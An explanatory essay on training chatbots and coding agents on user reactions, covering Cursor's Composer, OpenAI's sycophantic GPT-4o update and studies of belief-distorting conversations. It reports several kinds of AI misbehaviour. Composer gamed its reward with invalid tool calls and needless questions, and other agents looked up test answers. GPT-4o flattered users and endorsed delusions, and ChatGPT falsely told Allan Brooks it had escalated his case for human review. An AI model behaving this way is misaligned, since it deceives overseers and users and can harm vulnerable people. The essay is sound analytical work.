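If programmers accept one in ten suggestions in some situation, each suggestion shown there earns an average reward of −0.15. A model that shows a suggestion half the time would average 0.5 × (−0.15), or −0.075. Showing it only a fifth of the time would improve the average to −0.03, and never showing it would raise the average to 0. The gradient therefore pushes the model towards showing nothing in that situation, without needing a separate estimate of the chance of acceptance.

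The formula holds only if the average covers actions chosen by the model that is being trained. After an update, the old records describe the previous model's behaviour. In the example, they would still be full of rejections from when the model showed the suggestion half the time. Training on them again would keep penalising something the new model seldom does, and they would contain no reactions to whatever it does instead. Frequent releases are therefore a requirement of the method as well as a commercial choice, because Cursor has to release each new version to collect the data for the next step. Releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours when the company described the system.

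The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to ignore. Training on users' reactions made the product less intrusive because the reward included a penalty for every unwanted suggestion. Meta's reward, which was based on hearts, had no such penalty, so an annoying message scored zero, the same as an ordinary one.

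Pressing Tab still shows only that a suggestion looked right at the time. A programmer can accept a faulty line and delete it ten minutes later, and the simplified version of the reward would count that suggestion as a success.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Companies usually train such agents in simulated programming environments. Jackson and colleagues, writing about Composer, argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than its user, and that training on real sessions avoids having to guess how people would respond.

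Cursor starts each five-hour cycle by collecting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from sessions with the current version. Each update needs a large batch of data because users' responses are a noisy signal. Cursor converts these responses into rewards, adjusts all of the model's weights, and releases the new version unless its tests show that something has become significantly worse. A five-hour cycle leaves little time for slower safety tests.

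In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The shorter delays also make the other two figures harder to interpret. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay to Chai's replies, conversations became 3% shorter, so some of Composer's users may have complained less because they waited less.

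Live training was a small part of how Cursor built the model. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, research lead Federico Cassano explains that people won't use a bad model, so live training can't get the feedback it needs unless the model is already good. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides some of the computing infrastructure, adds that a simulation can make 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them, whereas a live request produces one. A failed live attempt also reaches a customer instead of just wasting some processor time. He calls live training the "cherry on top". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes large-scale reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions.

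Even so, live training produced two clear cases of reward hacking. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions called tool calls. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

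In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave it no reason ever to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Engineers noticed this while monitoring the system and changed the reward.

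Both cases follow the same reward calculation as Tab. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure −1 and a discarded example 0. Breaking the tool call then gives a higher expected reward than attempting the task whenever the chance of success is below 50%, just as making no suggestion does for Tab below 25%. Tab's designers deliberately let their model do nothing without a penalty, whereas the company left Composer a similar option by accident, and the model learned to use it during ordinary training.

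### When users expose cheating

Cursor's two cases only partly support its defence of live training, which is that real users expose cheating and so turn each attempt into a bug report. Engineers found and fixed both faults, but by the company's account, they discovered the model's needless questions by watching the rate of edits. Users could object to the questions, but their reactions were not enough to stop the behaviour from spreading.

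Cursor has also caught cheating without help from customers. During simulated training, Composer 2 began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes stopped using any tool except the command line, so Cursor added rewards to discourage these habits. *Recursive Model Improvement* (Robinson, 2026), a talk by a Cursor engineer, describes agents that searched a project's version history for the finished solution or looked online for copies of the answers to public tests. In each case, somebody looked at what the model was doing, and live users can add to that scrutiny but not replace it.

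Meta's trial is harder to reconcile with the defence. Users of the most heavily trained version saw the most farewells, including pointless ones, and gave it 28% more hearts. Some of the increase probably came from its warmer tone, but the paper doesn't separate the effect of tone from that of the goodbyes. The trial succeeded by the measure Meta had chosen, and the researchers recognised the cheating by reading conversations and counting how often one word appeared.

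The reward in Meta's experiment used only hearts, which users gave to 1 message in 1,000, although Meta also had a thumbs-down button and its analysis linked thumbs-down to lower retention. The reward therefore couldn't distinguish irritated users from contented ones when neither reacted. Cursor's measures include rejections, deleted edits and complaints, so an unhappy programmer can lower the score.

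Even with a different choice of button, users could correct a model only if they recognised a failure while the company was still collecting reactions, and responded in a way that lowered the model's reward. A program that crashes meets these conditions, but one with a security hole may run well for a year. When Cursor described the system, Composer usually received its feedback within an hour of an edit, so a flaw discovered months later would have come too late to affect its reward. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This would help with faults that are visible in the result, but not with hidden ones.

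Comfort and personal advice often meet none of the conditions. If a user asks whether to break off contact with a sister and the AI says they are right to, they can't see how the other choice would have turned out. They may feel better that evening and leave a heart. If they regret the decision a year later, they may blame the sister or themselves, and the company's records will still show a good reply. Hearts increased most in the conversations where such errors are hardest to detect.

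The difference between coding and conversation isn't absolute. People can check a chatbot's recipe by cooking it, and a programmer may ask an agent whether a design is any good and enjoy hearing that it is. Robinson says that Cursor tests when its models should push back and when they should trust a user who has confirmed a decision, and that users differ in the balance they want. A model trained on their reactions could learn to disagree with each user only as much as that user likes, which may be more or less than they need.

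Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. This should stop a model from saying goodbye in the middle of a conversation, because annotators would see that such a reply was useless. It would do less to prevent bad advice that annotators also found kind and sensible. Han and colleagues also point out that training on users' reactions is harder to understand, because users define what earns the reward and researchers have to work out afterwards what the model has learned.

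### Training for one organisation or one person

All of these companies trained shared models on many people's reactions. By late 2026, Cursor had said publicly only that it was exploring training for particular customers. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training suits such specialised versions well, because the reactions come from the people the model will serve, but they give no results.

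Companies are further along in specialising a model for a whole product than in personalising one for each user. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor wants to devote all of a model's capacity to software engineering inside Cursor, and he recommends the same approach to other companies that have a heavily used product to optimise. Dzhulgakov said that Fireworks helps many customers with reinforcement learning. Such a model adapts to one company's product but is the same for all of that product's users.

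A single user gives very little feedback, which limits companies' ability to train a model for each person. Someone who receives 20 replies a day and leaves hearts at the average rate would leave one about every seven weeks. Meta trained its reward model on 100,000 hearts, which that person would need nearly 14,000 years to leave. Ordinary follow-up messages are much more common. The experiment that trained models on these messages used 14,000 conversations, which someone who has ten a day would produce in about four years.

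These numbers help explain why the per-user methods described earlier start from a shared model. The need for fresh data is another obstacle to giving each customer its own model. Only that customer's sessions would show how the model currently behaves, so a small organisation would have to accept slow or very noisy updates. A separate model is more realistic for a large employer with thousands of programmers.

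A company might be doing more than it has announced. Meta removed the numbers from its chart of predicted and actual hearts, and Cassano would not describe Composer's reward signal when Sequoia's interviewer asked about it. Companies have mostly published failures they had already fixed or contained, such as the broken tool calls and version 12, and the posts about Tab and Composer also promote the products. So the fact that no company has published a commercial system that retrains a large model for each user is weak evidence that none exists.

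Cursor's plans have become harder to follow since SpaceX bought the company. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the purchase was complete and that access to SpaceX's processors would let it build stronger models. The models menu on that announcement included both Composer and SpaceX's Grok, but in early November the menu on Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software* page listed only Grok. Hunt (2026) reports in *Grok Build* that SpaceX said on 30 November it would merge Cursor into a product called Grok Build. Customers will still be able to choose models from Anthropic and Google. Neither the August announcement nor Hunt mentions whether the five-hour cycle is still running, or whether programmers' reactions are now used to train Grok.

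## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: what the investigations established

Meta and Cursor found their models' unwanted behaviour in trials or by monitoring a product for programmers. In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released a version of its default model, GPT-4o, that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two explanations, and journalists later interviewed its staff, so outsiders know more about this update than about most changes to a chatbot.

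### From A/B test to rollback

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many slightly different versions of the update. They kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users. Staff came to call the winning version HH. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

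OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users began complaining right away. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another pitched a joke company selling excrement on a stick, and ChatGPT called the idea genius in a reply that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying conversation, in which a user reported giving up medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

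Most of these examples come from social media, where people were baiting the chatbot into ridiculous answers. They show what it would endorse, but not how often it did so in ordinary use. OpenAI's own description doesn't depend on them. The company said the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering people.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reported that on Tuesday 29 April Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow.

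### OpenAI's explanation

In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In its second, on 2 May, it said the update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

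The company had tested the changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. Changes can pass separate tests and still favour flattery when combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward gives an honest reply an advantage of 0.20 over a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that advantage by 0.08. The honest reply still leads by 0.12 after any one change, so each change passes its own test, but the three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.04.

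In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Nathan Lambert (2025), the researcher whose warning about feedback loops Bogen quoted, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings, much as Meta did with hearts, and that this score was too easy to raise. He thinks reinforcement learning with several rewards always raises the simplest one. He also doubts the value of thumbs-up ratings. People click thumbs-down out of frustration, which gives a company some information, but he has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up.

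OpenAI was less sure about the role of memory. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Lambert points out that these effects are very hard to test, because a company would have to invent users whose stored histories cover the whole range of normal use.

### Why the checks didn't stop the release

| Check before release | Result | Why it didn't stop the update |
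|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | They weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Good enough to proceed | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers said the model felt slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response |
| A/B test | Users liked the model | The measures said too little about sycophancy |
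| A specific test for sycophancy | None | |

The lack of a sycophancy test is hard to excuse. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance and how models mirror users, but it had not yet made their work part of the release process.

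The two accounts differ over how clear the internal warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and too extravagant in its praise. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem as sycophancy. The employees were recalling the decision after it had gone badly, and the company had a reason to describe the warning as vague. In both accounts, experienced staff objected and their managers released the model because users liked it.

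OpenAI's post doesn't specify which patterns of use counted as "liked" in its A/B test. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the *Times* that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, which was controversial among researchers who didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, according to the employees, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important yardstick. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company watches this figure because people return to a product that is useful to them.

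Users' approval therefore favoured HH twice, first as a reward in training and then in the choice between versions. Neither of OpenAI's posts describes the candidates that lost. If they were less sycophantic than HH, the A/B test made the problem worse, and if they were equally sycophantic, the problem came from training.

### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback restored a late-March version that staff called GG, which was also sycophantic. During the episode, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

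Earlier versions had shown signs of trouble. In March, Altman and other executives received a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but weren't yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so the company couldn't tell how common such exchanges were.

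GG cannot have learned its flattery from the thumbs reward, which OpenAI introduced only in April. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a likelier source. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT had been asking users to choose between two replies, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions that relied heavily on it improved little on tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two models. Daily use also rose, which one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump". The report says some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

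The *Journal*'s account rests on unnamed people and doesn't establish why GG in particular was sycophantic. It does answer a question raised in May by Simon Willison, a software developer who follows these systems closely. He was surprised that OpenAI had only just begun to train on thumbs ratings after collecting them for years. OpenAI had already trained on other forms of user approval before the update added thumbs ratings.

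### How strong the causal evidence is

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and neither post reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. A full test would compare eight models, one for each combination of the three changes, including none. Each model would need its own training run, though a company could learn a lot from just two, one with the thumbs reward and one without. In the invented example above, removing any one of the three changes restores honesty's lead, so it would be misleading to name a single change as the cause.

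The *Times* reports a firmer finding than OpenAI's post does. Teams that examined what went into HH concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But like the post, the article describes no experiment, so its only evidence for this is the teams' judgement.

Outsiders first suspected the system prompt. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said were the system prompts from before and after the fix, and the earlier one told the model to match the user's "vibe". Willison reports that OpenAI later ruled this phrase out as the cause, and that other observers had seen it in the prompt long before the update. But Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Some other part of the prompt may have contributed.

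Meta's trial with hearts comes closer to the missing experiment. Its three versions differed only in the weight given to users' reactions, and the tone became more effusive as that weight increased. This makes OpenAI's account believable, but Meta's trial can't show how much of HH's behaviour came from the thumbs reward and how much from everything else.

A year later, OpenAI published a much more careful investigation of a less serious problem. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Users who chose the "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common in Nerdy replies as in others. OpenAI then compared replies to the same training tasks with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style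 scored the replies with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

The company had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as training went on, creature words increased by almost the same proportion without them. The habit also appeared in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting but whose training data contained many examples of the habit. No user feedback was involved, but the finding matters for personalised systems because a reward meant for one group's preferred style changed the model that everyone used. A similar audit for flattery would be harder, because software can count creature words but a person has to judge whether a compliment was deserved.

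### What the complaints corrected

The episode gives some support to the argument that fast feedback corrects mistakes. OpenAI's tests had missed the problem or failed to stop the release, and the public made it obvious in two days. But the correction came from people posting conversations on X and Reddit and explaining what was wrong with them. The same model had done better on clicks and return visits in the A/B test, so a company that relied only on its usual measures would have had less reason to reverse the update.

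The complaints also came from people who could recognise flattery. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, said he began receiving at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" by email when the update appeared, though he called this purely anecdotal. If he was right, many of the people most affected by the update were delighted with it, and their reactions would have counted in its favour.

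OpenAI withdrew the blatantly sycophantic version within days, after users complained about it and mocked it. GG, which was milder, drew no comparable backlash and stayed in place for months. GPT-4o remained the default model until August. By late November the *Times* had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT.

### A bug, or what the incentives would produce

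Lambert thinks too many people mistook a simple error of training and evaluation for malice. He wrote that staff who shape models' behaviour at the leading laboratories were not thinking about retention at all, and that OpenAI's culture favours useful output over engagement. He also sympathised with the decision to release the update, on the grounds that researchers learn to trust what they can measure. By his rough estimate, OpenAI had hundreds of good signals to weigh against a few testers' unease.

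Others saw the outcome as predictable. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke called flattery a dark pattern, meaning a design that manipulates users for a company's benefit. Georgetown Law's brief also stressed that companies gain from products people enjoy. It listed signs that OpenAI had been cutting back on safety before the update, such as departures from its safety teams and less time for testing. The timing is suggestive, but the brief doesn't show that a larger safety staff would have stopped this release. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the *Times* that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had tested the company's technology years earlier, when the companion app Replika was using it.

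*GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects several critics' objections to training on user feedback. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that the reward should never come from users. He reasoned that a model that cheats on a mathematics test gives some wrong answers, whereas one that cheats on a measure of users' reactions will try to "hack our minds". His rule would also forbid Cursor's training on accepted code, which used users' reactions to make the product less intrusive. Mowshowitz would let the expert testers block a release until someone persuaded them to allow it.

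Lambert and the critics are partly describing different people. The engineers who wrote the rewards may have had no interest in retention, as Lambert says, but the managers who chose between the candidates did look at it. None of the reporting shows that anyone intended to make the model flatter users, and OpenAI withdrew HH even though doing so somewhat damaged its reputation. But both the new reward and the A/B test favoured whatever pleased users, so an undetected mistake was much more likely to make the model too agreeable than too blunt.

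Researchers doubted that a quick repair would last. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University said that a full solution would need substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that training a model not to flatter may teach it to avoid flattery only "when it'll be obvious". In a later essay, *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler asked what OpenAI would have found if it had run the missing tests.

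### Changes of course since

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between personalities. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Long-term satisfaction is also a flawed measure, since a dependent user may report being satisfied. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. The company later told the *Journal* that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

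OpenAI designed GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, to be less effusive. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But many users found it cold, and OpenAI had removed GPT-4o when it launched the new model. One user told Altman that the upgrade had "killed off" a friend. After what Platformer described as an unusually large backlash, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. This was the second reversal users had forced in four months, after the earlier one over excessive flattery.

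In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had used the same label in the spring, when it assigned extra staff and money to the sycophancy problem. In December Altman went further and declared a "code red". According to Schechner and colleagues, he asked employees in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and more personalisation, and gave topping the LM Arena rankings as an example of the aim. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals and could now enjoy the benefits. A spokesperson said OpenAI balances user feedback against expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

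The product became warmer over the same months. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported that November's GPT-5.1 had a more conversational tone and new personality settings, including "Friendly" and "Quirky". In December OpenAI added controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji (Çıtak, *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, an update on 22 January 2026 made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Less than three weeks later, another update made it more "measured and grounded". This resembles the alternation that the theory of repeated retraining allows, with each version adjusted in response to complaints about the last. However, OpenAI hasn't published measurements that would show whether the swings are getting smaller.

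Unlike a single default, personality settings let users who dislike flattery turn it down. They also let users who want an assistant that always agrees with them ask for one, including some of the gameable users whom a safer default was meant to protect. Users can at least see a setting they have chosen, unlike behaviour that the model has learned from their clicks.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that newer models now offered what people had liked about GPT-4o and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). That figure understates the demand, because only subscribers could use the model and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a *Journal* report syndicated in To Vima, cites people briefed on the decision who said OpenAI had also found the model's potential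 for harm difficult to contain. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, many of them to save it, and some said it had kept them alive. At the same time, 13 lawsuits over suicides and breakdowns among ChatGPT users were before a California judge. OpenAI let business and education customers keep using the model in their customised chatbots until 3 April (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

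OpenAI still presents user feedback as a strength. It says that the wishes of GPT-4o's admirers "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it says in its release notes that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on problems that standard tests don't always detect. These phrases could describe either a reward built from millions of clicks or designers reading complaints and rewriting an instruction. Only the first would recreate the conditions of April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default, which uses fewer needless emoji and more personal information. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) observed that the changes could make people rely on ChatGPT more.

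## Conversation logs and case reports

The investigations of the April 2025 update dealt mainly with how OpenAI built and released it. Users' conversations are the most direct record of how an agreeable chatbot affects people. AI companies hold nearly all of these conversations, so the largest studies use company data. Journalists, lawyers and a former OpenAI employee have described individual cases in more detail.

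### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contained

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy first when they care more about the trees, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

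To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's. That is a loose standard, because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The team warns against treating the results as precise estimates.

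A transcript rarely shows what someone deeply values or what they did after closing the app, so these ratings measure only the potential for distortion. The team separately counted conversations with signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message Claude had written.

| What the conversation could distort | Typical severe case | Usual course | Signs that it took effect |
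|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude endorses a user's suspicion that relatives or the state are spying on them | Grew during the conversation | 0.048% of conversations |
| Value judgements | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and tells the user to leave | Stayed at a similar level | None found |
| Actions | Claude writes a user's romantic messages, and the user sends them unchanged | Mostly stayed at a similar level | 0.018% of conversations |

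Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but each was above one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

Less extreme cases were much more common in some subjects than in others. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of Claude use, which partly explains the low overall averages.

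Claude distorted beliefs much more often by endorsing what the user already believed, with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. Users asked for validation, received it and built further claims on it, and few tested those claims against reality. Chandra's team had simulated much the same process.

Distortion was also more common when users were in crisis, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. The higher rate of distortion could arise because the model had learned to single out gameable users, or because it treated everyone alike and people in crisis asked for reassurance more often. The team did not test whether Claude answered the same request differently for vulnerable people, so the study is not evidence of targeting.

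### What users approved of

The team also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This held across subjects, so it isn't merely because people who discuss relationships rate more generously than programmers.

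Approval ratings were well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that weren't really theirs. But ratings were still above average where there were signs that users had adopted a false belief.

Part of this contrast comes from how the team identified the cases. Signs of a distorted action often included regret, such as "I regretted it instantly", and people who say that are unlikely to click thumbs-up. Signs of an adopted belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. The ratings therefore can't show how often people notice that a chatbot has misled them. But they are consistent with the idea that people who notice may mark the conversation down, while people who still believe the falsehood have no reason to. Bob, in the theoretical example, also gave his highest ratings after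 his conversion.

If a company used these thumbs ratings as a reward, with nothing to offset them, replies that led people into lasting false beliefs would tend to raise the score. Advice that backfired quickly might lower it, provided the user came back to the same conversation to complain. The size of the effect is unknown for two reasons. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked nine useful answers and paid little attention to the tenth. Also, nobody recorded how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

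Users who rate responses may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 100 people receive the same flattering advice, which pleases 60 of them and upsets 40. If one in ten of the pleased users leaves a rating, but only one in forty of the upset users, the company receives six thumbs-up and one thumbs-down. It would see about 86% approval, although only 60% of the recipients were pleased.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, and a shift in who rates conversations could also explain part of this rise. The share increased sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it kept rising gradually for several months, so the new models can't fully explain the trend. Better models also give people less reason to complain about simple failures. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have this potential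 and 400 complaints about broken code disappear, the share rises from 5% to 8.3% even if the model treats people the same way. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

### A reward model that offered little protection

Companies usually train on several signals at once, so the team also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt an assistant into distorting replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used best-of-N sampling, which keeps whichever of N replies the reward model scores highest, with a larger N simulating stronger training.

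Increasing N hardly changed the share of distorting replies. The reward model did not show the preference found in users' thumbs ratings, but it also did not consistently select safer replies when some were available. The prompts were deliberately difficult, and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent, sometimes classifying identical advice differently depending on whether the reply added a phrase such as "but you know best".

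OpenAI believes that its main reward had been holding sycophancy in check before the April 2025 update weakened that reward's influence. A main reward that is neutral towards sycophancy on average can't do this, so if a company adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to such a reward, even a small weight on the ratings could decide which replies training favours.

### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

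OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. Sharma's team cites a figure of 800 million weekly users for that month, which would mean about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with potentially heightened attachment.

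OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem, checked them with outside clinicians and searched real conversations for matches. The company warns that such rare events are hard to count and that its estimates may change substantially. To find most of the real cases, it has to accept some false alarms. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system finds four-fifths of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of all users, the reported rate will be 0.07%, and more than two-fifths of the users flagged will have shown no such signs.

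OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave a higher figure for weekly users, more than 900 million, but no new percentages. At the old rates, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show heightened attachment. The rates may have changed, since OpenAI had replaced its models and rewritten its definitions.

These percentages can't be compared with Sharma's, because OpenAI counted people who showed signs of distress, whatever ChatGPT replied, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude could distort someone's thinking. OpenAI also had no comparison group, so its estimates don't distinguish users whom ChatGPT made worse from those who would have become manic that week without using a chatbot.

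### Allan Brooks and the million-word conversation

Jared Moore and colleagues (2026) studied chat logs shared by 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group for such users, so the logs are useful for studying how these conversations develop but not for estimating how often they happen.

The best-documented single case is that of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto with no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reports that he talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025)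 reports that a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break free of the delusion.

With Brooks's permission, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler read the whole transcript, which is longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency about security flaws. ChatGPT also treated supposed signals from Brooks's future self as evidence that he couldn't die.

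When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it was escalating the matter internally, and later said that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". ChatGPT could do neither. It repeated the claim so insistently that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether it had added the feature. OpenAI confirmed that it hadn't.

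Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing severe psychological harm and offering his transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it stored. After he objected, another message advised him to give a thumbs-down to any reply that was wrong or "otherwise problematic". A thumbs-down could mark a reply as bad, but it could not record that the user had spent three weeks believing he had to save the world. During those weeks, he would have ranked among ChatGPT's most loyal customers by daily use.

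Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, and he told Nolan that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI responded that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT replies to people in distress and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions.

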